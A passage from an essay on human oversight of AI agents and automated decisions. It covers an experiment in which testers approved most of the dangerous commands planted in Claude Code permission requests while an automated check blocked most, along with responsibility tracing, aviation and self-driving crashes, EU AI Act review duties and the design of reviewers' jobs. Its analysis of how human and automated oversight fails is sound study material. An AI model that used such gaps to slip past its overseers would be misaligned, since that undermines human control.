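An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ever ran. They also gave the same commands to an automated classifier that blocks actions it labels destructive or irreversible. The table below is derived from Anthropic's published totals.

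| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the check caught 89.0%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so requiring both to approve a command would have raised the share caught to just 89.6%. The testers' own catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

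The tracking condition helps explain why habitual approval is not control. It is met only if a person's answer would change if the command were different. After 50 requests, testers approved about 95% of dangerous commands, close to the 97% of all requests that ordinary users approve. By then, whether a command was dangerous made hardly any difference to their answer. Testers could refuse commands and were responsible for approving them, but they no longer had the attention needed to refuse the dangerous ones.

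Anthropic sells the product and gains if agents can run for longer without interruption. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, and developers might be more careful with their own files. Both could exaggerate the gap, though it is very large. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users were not randomly assigned to the two methods and an AI model graded the harm.

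People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that many of them read the plans, which makes a plan a better point to ask for a decision than the fiftieth command in a series. It does not show that they would notice a dangerous plan, because they may be rejecting plans because they want something different.

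Many users have also chosen to receive fewer requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with requests switched off.

Supervision also changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users interrupt the agent in 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also approve everything automatically more often than new users, who do so in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic interprets these differences as a shift from approving each action beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder is more skeptical and stresses that experienced users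 do not intervene much more often.

Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the rate nearly doubles but still leaves 91 turns in 100 uninterrupted. Experienced users may be better at noticing trouble, or they may give the agent harder tasks that go wrong more often. To tell whether their supervision is better, researchers would need to know which turns needed interrupting and which ones users interrupted.

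In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. The agent now goes back to asking the user only in some cases, such as when the check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session and the agent cannot make progress. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This gives the most dangerous decisions to people, who did worse than the automated check in the experiment. It could be good advice, because someone who gets one request a day about her own company's database is in a different position from a tester on the fiftieth request, but the experiment did not test reviewers in her position.

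A user who no longer sees individual commands cannot stop them, so responsibility for a command that the check wrongly allows should move mostly to the company that designed the check. The user is still responsible for what she asked the agent to do and where she let it work.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* supports a similar division. It draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of a supervisor's five tasks: planning the work, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Because monitoring is the hardest to sustain, the paper relies on a normative agenda set beforehand and inspection afterwards.

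In return, the person who sets the agent's rules has to answer for what it does even when she is not at fault. This seems to break the rule that responsibility should match ability, since she could not have stopped the action when it happened. The paper's defence is that she could have taken precautions earlier, and that answering for something is different from being to blame for it. The defence works if she was able to take those precautions. If she could not have foreseen what the agent might do, or if the agent ignored the limits she set, she had little more ability at the start than the tester had after 50 requests.

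## Linking outcomes to people who understand and answer for them

When responsibility moves from a user to a company, each person in the company may know only part of how the product works. The fourth property therefore requires explicit links between what a machine does and what particular people decided. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a forward link and a backward link. The forward link holds if people know, when they make a morally important decision, that they are responsible for it, even if a machine carries it out. The backward link holds if someone can readily trace an outcome back to the decisions that led to it.

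A system can have one link without the other. A recruiter might think hard about whom a hiring program's pass mark will exclude, but if nobody records who set the mark, a rejected applicant cannot find out whom to ask. Or the program might store the recruiter's name beside every rejection even though the recruiter has never considered what the mark does. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that explicit links may demand more than the original tracing condition, but they want them so that an outsider can check whether the condition holds.

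### From a value to a requirement

One way to design such links is to draw a value hierarchy, a method that the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed in 2013. Values go at the top, norms (properties or capabilities that the product should have) in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) uses privacy as an example. In one setting, the people affected might take privacy to mean informed consent, confidentiality and the ability to have their data erased. The design requirement for consent might be that the software processes none of a person's data until that person has explicitly opted in.

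The hypothetical hierarchy below does the same for the hiring program. Its top value is that the employer should be answerable to applicants.

| Norm | Requirement | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever sets the pass mark knows whom it will exclude | Before anyone can save a new mark, the program shows how many of last year's applicants it would have rejected, by age and sex | Forward |
| A rejected applicant can get reasons from someone able to defend them | The employer names a recruiter for each vacancy, who has to reply within ten days | Forward and backward |
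| An investigator can reconstruct any rejection | The program stores the score, the pass mark, the software version and the name of whoever last changed them | Backward |

The lower levels do not follow logically from the higher ones, so a design team has to check them in both directions. Working down, the team asks whether the norms are an appropriate and sufficient response to the value, and working up, it asks what each requirement is for. According to Aizenberg and van den Hoven, a requirement can be a means to the norm, a goal that contributes to it, something that makes it possible without contributing directly, or the removal of an obstacle. Storing the software version only makes an explanation possible, so applicants would still need someone to talk to.

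The hierarchy mainly helps people identify specific points of disagreement, but it does not show a team which norms to choose. There is also little research on how to get from abstract values to concrete requirements. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (2026) cites a recent systematic review that found only two studies on this.

### Logs, roles and the duty to check

Many machines already log what they do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want organisations to log the relevant human decisions as well, including those about design and policy. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms for disaster response, Longo (2026) adds that a log should record people's reasons at the time as well as the outcome. Otherwise, a reviewer who knows the outcome may judge a sensible decision careless.

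Longo also gives each role its own responsibility and way of accounting for it. Interface engineers use design reviews and tests to account for whether the display communicates uncertainty faithfully. Operators use mission logs and later reviews to account for how they interpreted the display and decided when to intervene. The commander answers for the mission's goals and acceptable risks, and the organisation answers for training and procedures. Investigators will tend to miss mistakes made in the other roles if only the operator's actions are recorded.

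Training and licensing are meant to ensure that the person in a role understands it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a commander with too little training may not feel that a weapon's actions are her own, even if her legal obligations are strict. Operator licensing should therefore cover what operators answer for as well as how to operate the system.

The pilot has a duty to check beforehand that the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do. Van den Hoven calls this a meta-task responsibility, and it applies to other operators too. A recruiter, for instance, should find out whether she can reverse a rejection before she agrees to be the named contact. If the program's designers made it impossible for her to find out, responsibility traces back to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this to a well-known case in ethics, in which an army captain tells a man called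 Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot or all of them will be. The captain is responsible for the death because he set up the choice.

### Many hands

When many people in a large organisation contribute to a result, it can be unclear who is responsible for it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it predates AI. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes what automated driving adds to the problem. A car may have a driver, a manufacturer, a supplier of digital systems and another supplier of machine learning, and some of the data come from other drivers. One agency sets the standards, another regulates traffic and a third licenses drivers. After a crash, each of these people and organisations may truthfully say they could not have foreseen the combined effect of the others' contributions.

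The table gives an example and a remedy for each of the four responsibility gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe. The remedies follow from their account of tracing.

| Gap | Example | Who has to be able to do what |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | An avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Someone must have the knowledge, skill and motivation to prevent it |
| Moral accountability | A doctor cannot explain her diagnosis to a patient because she relied on an opaque program | The doctor must understand the program well enough to explain her decision |
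| Public accountability | A contractor cannot or will not explain mistakes in a system that allocates welfare benefits | Public officials, and not only the contractor, must be able to explain it |
| Active responsibility | A manager sincerely believes that limiting her product's harm is not her job | The manager must know her obligation and be able and willing to meet it |

The active responsibility gap can also arise in people who know their obligations. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention soldiers who know the law of war but have not learned to resist pressure from their superiors to use a new weapon unlawfully.

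Some philosophers doubt that every gap needs closing. Simpson and Müller argue that bridges sometimes collapse when no one is to blame, and that society accepts this if engineers have made the risk as low as technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but they object to letting engineers set the threshold. They note that courts judging medical negligence have moved away from relying only on what other doctors consider reasonable.

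Another proposal, from Nyholm, Lang and their co-authors, is that people involved in opaque medical AI voluntarily take some responsibility for harm for which they are not strictly to blame. Patients would then at least have someone to turn to. But volunteers who do not understand the program would be no better able to prevent the next mistake.

### Why knowledge and accountability have to meet

People may see no reason to act on a fault they don't answer for, and they can't act on one they don't know about. The imagined weapon had this problem because its programmers knew its limits but its commanders accepted responsibility for it. A group can do what no single member could, but only if the director who can stop the product learns in time what the engineer knows.

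A log alone does not link outcomes to people who understand and answer for them. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, a log would have shown that a person approved 910 of them. The backward link would have been perfect, but the forward link would have been mostly missing. Longo warns that organisations come to treat responsibility as something they can secure with logs and formal authorisations. Operators may then get another confirmation prompt without any better chance to object.

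Explaining the machine's reasoning is also only a partial answer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci observe that some systems can be understood only after the fact, slowly, and by a few experts. They add that responsibility does not always require an explanation. A manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour is responsible for that choice, even if she could never explain what the car did.

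### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both had flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings, so the software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

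*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by a US House of Representatives committee, examines who knew what about the aircraft. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. The safety case assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), about the test.

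Boeing later extended MCAS to work at low speeds. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA staff about this change. Those staff were responsible for pilot training and had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

| Group | What it knew about MCAS before the first crash | What it answered for |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's engineers | How it worked, and that it relied on one sensor | Design and safety analysis |
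| Boeing's technical pilots | By late 2016, that it also worked at low speeds | Information for manuals and training |
| FAA staff in charge of training | Only the earlier, narrower version | Training requirements |
| Airline pilots | Almost nothing | The flight |

The pilots, who had the most direct responsibility for the passengers, therefore knew the least about the software. They could not fulfil the duty to check whether they were able to override it, because they had never heard of it. Boeing also had a financial reason to keep training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

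The Lion Air crash shows the danger of an incomplete log. The same aircraft had malfunctioned in the same way the day before, and its crew had saved it by switching off the motor that MCAS used. According to the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee (2019), the crew's log entry mentioned neither this nor the stall warning that had continued throughout the flight. The mechanics and the next crew therefore lacked information that might have prevented the crash.

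The FAA's response to the first MAX crash is harder for defenders of tracing to explain. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency had already ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault, and it let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash happened even though one organisation, the FAA, by then had both the knowledge of the risk and the authority to ground the aircraft.

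### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as other things, and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it could not predict where she was going. When it recognised the emergency, it delayed braking for another second, a feature meant to prevent false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

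The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking at her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact.

The NTSB gave the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and although a camera filmed the drivers, managers rarely reviewed the recordings. Prosecutors, however, decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company, and in 2020 they charged only the driver, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

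Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider it too simple to treat the driver as the only person in control. They think Uber and Arizona's authorities share some of the blame and owe the victim's relatives and the public an explanation. Uber had decided to test unfinished features on public roads, and the authorities had made this possible because they wanted to attract technology companies.

### Moral crumple zones

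Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can protect the technology's reputation much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. After an accident, the operator takes the moral and legal blame despite having had only limited control. Within days of the Tempe crash, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver.

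Elish distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating because a system's structure can produce it without anyone intending it. Aviation rules in the United States make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. The authorities also count an autopilot as working correctly if it hands over control with the specified time to spare. If the pilot then fails, the software has still met its standard, so the failure can only be attributed to the pilot.

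Not every accident creates a crumple zone. In the mid-1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several cancer patients massive overdoses. If a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose while its screen indicated that it had not. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish attributes this partly to timing, because the public heard about the overdoses almost two years after the first, when investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Crumple zones are more likely after a sudden, well-publicised accident, when reporters need an explanation before anyone has examined the software.

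The Tempe crash only partly fits Elish's definition. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so this driver had more control than the definition suggests. But Uber's safety plan depended on one person watching an uneventful road for hours, which psychologists had long known people do badly. Blaming the driver was reasonable, but prosecuting nobody else was a mistake because it left Uber with less reason to change the job.

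### Whether accountability changes behaviour

Tracing outcomes to people can prevent harm only if people decide more carefully when they know they will have to answer for the decision. Psychologists have tested this on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the aid had failed to report, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Making students answer for other things, such as their response time, did not reduce these errors. By the same logic, an employer that holds recruiters to account for speed should not expect them to catch the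 program's errors.

*Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports a less encouraging result from an earlier experiment with professional pilots. Telling some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, did check the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers looked for this correlation afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The result is still a problem for designers, because giving people a responsibility is much easier than making them feel responsible.

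A wider review by Lerner and Tetlock, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), helps to explain why results vary. People think more carefully if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it. It also helps if their audience is well informed, has views they don't know, and cares about how they decided as well as the outcome. People who already know what the audience thinks tend to agree with it, and those who have already decided tend to defend their decision. A log can therefore improve decisions if operators know that a competent person will regularly read it and ask about their reasoning. Uber recorded its drivers on camera, but they were under little such pressure because hardly anyone watched the recordings.

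### What incident reporting did in aviation

Hiding mistakes is a long-standing problem in aviation. In 1975, the FAA invited American pilots to report incidents, but few trusted an agency that could suspend their licences. The following year NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead.

A 2001 Danish law required air traffic controllers and pilots to report incidents and made failing to do so an offence. It kept the reports confidential and protected people from punishment if they reported promptly, with exceptions such as accidents and drug or alcohol abuse. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year. Reports of aircraft coming too close to each other rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50.

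The paper attributes the increase to controllers reporting incidents they would previously have kept quiet about for fear of sanctions. The increase is good evidence that the law changed what people disclosed, but not that flying became safer, because nobody compared Denmark with a similar country that had no such law. The reform also both required people to report and protected them when they did, so we cannot tell from the figures how much each contributed. The American experience suggests that protection matters a good deal.

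### The objection that tracing creates scapegoats

A rule that every outcome must be traceable to a person may encourage organisations to name someone, whether or not they are the right person. A hospital could name a junior doctor as the owner of a diagnostic program and consider the matter settled. The search for a responsible person can also be narrow. In the 737 MAX case, US prosecutors charged only one individual, a Boeing technical pilot whose lawyers called him a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in 2022.

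Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that tracing is meant to prevent both scapegoating and impunity. The person to whom a harm is traced must have had the knowledge, capacity and motivation to prevent it, so naming someone on a form is not enough. If the junior doctor cannot change or stop the program, the hospital's system does not meet this condition.

This is a good defence of the condition, but it does not protect the junior doctor from a hospital that applies the condition badly. Organisations will be tempted to name someone without giving them the time and authority to act, because naming is much easier. One safeguard is to ask, before anyone accepts a role, which outcomes they could actually stop. Another is to let investigators reach different verdicts. Longo suggests distinguishing people who were overloaded or not competent for the task, people who culpably broke a rule, and people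 who reasonably disagreed with the rule. An overloaded operator needs a redesigned job, and punishing her would mainly lead her colleagues to record less in the log.

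## Organising human review of automated decisions

Organisations that automate decisions about jobs, loans, welfare benefits, medical scans or students' work often have a person review the results. These reviewers rarely have to act within seconds, as a driver does, but they may have hundreds of cases to get through and never learn which of their decisions were right. Whether they help depends on which cases they see, how much time they have, what they can change and how often they overturn a correct decision. Their employer determines most of these factors when it designs the job.

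### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include many that help decide whom to hire, who gets credit or benefits and how well students have done, as well as AI in some medical devices. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

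- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

The supplier can build the means for human oversight into the product or specify measures for its customers to take. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* also requires customers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

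This covers much of what Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mean by compatible representations and by ability and authority. But Article 14 gives no way to measure whether oversight is effective. It sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch and no limit on how many correct decisions she may overturn. A reviewer who is aware of automation bias may also still be subject to it.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were late.

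| System | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, welfare and education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change to their design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without such a change |

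A bank that installs a lending program in mid-2027 may therefore never have to meet Article 14, provided the program's design stays much the same. A welfare agency that installs one at the same time has until August 2030 to comply. The regulation also relaxed companies' more general duty to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding.

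### Policies that assume review works

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches. Twenty policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. An agency can get around the first kind by having an official approve whatever the machine recommends. The second kind allows officials to disagree with the machine but does not help them notice when they should.

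Green argues that people cannot do what policies requiring human oversight of algorithms expect of them, and that these policies make faulty algorithms look safe to adopt and let agencies and their suppliers avoid accountability for them. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the case before the agency could use the algorithm.

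Others have also called for attention to the whole arrangement of people and machines. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, want lawmakers to regulate the system that a person and a machine form together instead of carelessly adding a person to the machine. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, write of "encircling" the AI used for public benefits with human oversight, so that oversight doesn't rest with one person at one point in the process.

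Green's demand that agencies produce evidence is more convincing than the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. In Google DeepMind's study of fact-checking, people did better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. An agency that had to produce evidence might find that review helps in some cases and does harm in others.

### How review can lower accuracy

Suppose a program makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 20 of them wrong. A reviewer checks them all, catches 70% of the errors and overturns 10% of the correct decisions. She corrects 14 errors and misses 6, but she also overturns 98 of the 980 correct decisions. This leaves 104 decisions wrong and lowers accuracy from 98% to 89.6%.

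Review raises accuracy only if it corrects more decisions than it spoils. If *e* is the program's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *o* the share of correct decisions she overturns, this means:

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*o*

To improve accuracy in this example, the reviewer would have to overturn fewer than 14 of the 980 correct decisions, or about 1.4%. Training her to spot more errors would not be enough, because even if she caught all 20 errors, she would still lower accuracy to 90.2%.

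| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
| One reviewer checks everything | 14 | 98 | 89.6% |
| She catches every error | 20 | 98 | 90.2% |
| She overturns only 1% of correct decisions | 14 | About 10 | 98.4% |
| Two reviewers must agree to overturn a decision | About 10 | About 10 | 98.0% |
| One reviewer checks 50 flagged decisions, 10 of them wrong | 7 | 4 | 98.3% |

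An employer could reduce wrong overturns by requiring the reviewer to give a specific reason for each overturn. Requiring a second reviewer to agree also helps, but in this example it only restores the original accuracy. That result assumes the two reviewers judge independently, which they may not do if the second can see the first's answer.

In the last row, the same reviewer gets only the flagged cases. With her rates, review raises accuracy only where the program is wrong more than 12.5% of the time. It is wrong in 2% of all cases but in 20% of the flagged ones. It is difficult to find a flag, such as low confidence or missing documents, that picks out errors this well. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, also concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement matters particularly in ambiguous cases.

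Selecting cases also means the reviewer sees errors more often. At five minutes a case, checking all 1,000 takes more than 83 hours, and she comes across an error about once every four hours. Checking the 50 flagged cases takes about four hours, with an error every 25 minutes. Since people are poor at watching for rare events, she might catch a larger share of the errors she sees. The other 10 errors are among the 950 decisions that nobody checks, so the organisation should still review a small random sample of those to detect whether the program gets worse.

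### When some errors cost more

Accuracy counts every error equally, but errors are often not equally serious. Suppose that in each of the 1,000 decisions a program judged a scan to show no tumour, and that it was wrong in 20 of them. The reviewer who checks everything finds 14 of the missed tumours and calls 98 healthy patients back for another test. Accuracy falls to 89.6%, as before, but the hospital may still be right to keep the reviewer.

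If missing a tumour is *k* times as bad as calling a healthy patient back, her review does more good than harm when 14*k* is greater than 98, so when *k* is more than 7. Most patients would probably put it much higher. The general condition is:

*kec* > (1 − *e*)*o*

A lender could do the same calculation. Suppose a program approves 1,000 loans, and 20 of the borrowers will default. A reviewer stops 14 of the bad loans and 98 good ones. This benefits the lender if a default costs it more than seven times what it earns from a good loan. But the calculation leaves out the 98 people who lose a loan they would have repaid. Choosing *k* therefore means deciding whose reasons count, and an organisation should not leave that decision to whichever reviewer is on duty.

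It also matters whom the errors harm. A reviewer might overturn only 1% of correct decisions, but nearly all of those reversals might go against applicants of one nationality.

### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether reviewers prevent discrimination. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play the part of applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. The researchers used the results to train programs to predict how well an applicant would do. One version used age, education, income and an interview score. The other, discriminatory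 version also used gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They earned more if an applicant they had chosen had done well. The researchers gave 474 of them the fair AI, 477 the discriminatory AI and 460 no AI. Those with an AI were told whether it took gender and nationality into account, and were shown how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. They could always overrule the AI.

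| Help | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No bias found | Bias remained |
| Discriminatory AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking the AI's advice, and as a group they earned no more with an AI than without one.

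The reviewers often overrode the AI, but their overrides did not remove its bias. Their own preferences for certain kinds of applicant affected their choices just as much with an AI as without one. Gaudeul and colleagues had worried that a fair AI would help biased people discriminate more precisely, but they found no sign of this.

These professionals had much of what Article 14 requires, including a warning about the system's limitations, an explanation of its output and the power to override it. The European Commission (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

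The experiment is good evidence for the first part of that conclusion. It is weaker evidence of how often recruiters would override an AI at work, because the applicants were strangers who had done two short tasks and nobody could sue over the result. The participants' pay also gave them a reason to use gender if they thought it predicted performance.

Thirteen of the professionals took part in follow-up interviews and workshops, where they said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. A reviewer who does this makes the system respond to the employer's reasons, which is little help if the employer is the source of the problem. The professionals also wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

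### Dividing the work of oversight

One person who sees one applicant at a time cannot do all of this checking. A framework from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, therefore divides oversight into several jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which presents the framework, defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. Somebody has to assign this work, and it is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

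The framework separates a task, such as assessing applicants, from its oversight. For each, the designers describe the goal, the technology, the people and the organisation. They then plan at least three kinds of oversight, which cover single decisions as they happen, the system's overall performance, and its compliance with laws and contracts.

Gaube and colleagues use the example of a program that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores applicants from 0 to 100. Poor sound leads to transcription errors, especially for people whose first language is not English, and those errors can lower an applicant's score.

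| Overseer | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | Sound quality and transcription errors for one applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Technician | Accuracy and differences between groups over time | Warn the others or stop the program |
| Compliance officer | Reports of possible unfairness | Warn the others, stop the program and suggest a remedy |

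The technician is there because some faults show up only across many cases. Suppose the program passes 30% of native English speakers and 20% of equally good applicants who learned English later. A hiring manager who saw 20 of the later learners would see about 4 pass instead of 6, which could easily be chance. A technician with data on 2,000 of them would see about 400 pass instead of 600, which is very unlikely to be chance.

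Each overseer is the controller in a feedback loop: they monitor the task, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. Gaube and colleagues list what can break the loop:

- **Monitoring** fails if the information is not available, if the overseer does not notice it, or if she misinterprets it.
- **Intervention** fails if the overseer lacks the skill, authority or willingness to act, or if the action is not feasible, for example because it takes too long or costs too much.

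An employer can use the list to find out why its reviewers miss errors. If the transcription errors never appear on the hiring manager's screen, training her to look for them won't help. If she notices them but has a target of 40 applicants a day, she needs more time. In the worked example she is also responsible for filling the post quickly, so assessing applicants independently makes her look slower. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting an AI's output quickly. The employer could count review as work and set aside hours for it.

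The researchers applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they noticed that two overseers might each leave a problem for the other to handle. This suggests the template helps people find gaps in a plan, but the researchers did not measure whether teams that use it prevent more harm.

Their hiring example also leaves out the hardest decision, which is how many transcription errors are too many. It has all the overseers intervene according to their training, duties and discretion. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study wanted guidance on that decision. An employer could, for instance, have the manager ignore the score whenever more than one word in ten is wrong, and check later whether that threshold was sensible.

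### Reviewing as a job

Most experiments on oversight last an hour or so, while real reviewers may do the work for months. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight tutors on a German university statistics course. An AI assistant helped the course's 159 students with exercises. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to read at least five anonymous conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved.

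The researchers attended the tutors' weekly meetings, held two workshops and handed out four questionnaires. The tutors found the workload manageable and had enough freedom in how they did it, but they disliked the repetition, the lack of contact with students and not knowing whether their comments made any difference. One called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

In week 9, the researchers added five features to the interface and used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions.

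| Change | Aim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for choosing conversations | More variety and control | Tutors chose more interesting cases, but the work was still repetitive |
| Page for sharing conversations | Contact with other tutors | Created what one tutor called "a sense of community" |
| Messages to students | Contact with students | Little sense of connection, as students were anonymous and could not reply |
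| Inbox with comments on tutors' feedback | A better grasp of the job | Tutors valued it but wanted comments more often |
| Button for saving conversations | Control over timing | Little needed, though one tutor used it to set cases aside for discussion |
| Revised instructions for the assistant | Visible results | Tutors valued it but still doubted that their work mattered |

Better screens could make the tutors' work more interesting and less lonely, but could not give their comments more effect on the assistant. The lecturer wanted to check the comments' quality before letting them affect students, so the comments changed the assistant only once in three months. The tutors could observe the assistant but hardly influence it, and a progress bar or a message of thanks would only have hidden this. To fix the problem, the course would have had to use the comments regularly and tell the tutors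 what had changed.

The tutors also had no agreed standard for good answers, including how much of a hint the assistant could give before it was doing the exercise for the student. One tutor noticed treating something as a problem in one conversation and seeing it "as the opposite" in another. An interface can reveal such disagreements and give people somewhere to discuss them, but someone responsible for the course still has to decide what the assistant should do.

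The questionnaire results only partly match what the tutors said. After the changes, seven of the eight tutors rated their ability to master the task higher. But all except one rated their sense of connection the same or lower, despite praising the sharing page. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page made the tutors more aware of what had been missing. The study covered only eight tutors and about three weeks of the new interface, so the ratings could also have changed for other reasons, such as approaching exams. It did not measure whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes, so it is evidence only about the quality of the job.

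Because the tutors reviewed conversations afterwards, they could skip most of the 2,493 interactions. They could not have checked every answer before a student saw it. But a correction comes too late for the student who got the bad answer. The delay may be acceptable for a statistics exercise, since the student can ask a tutor the following week. If a program stops somebody's housing benefit, the agency should either review the decision before it takes effect or be able to reverse it before the rent is due.

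### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

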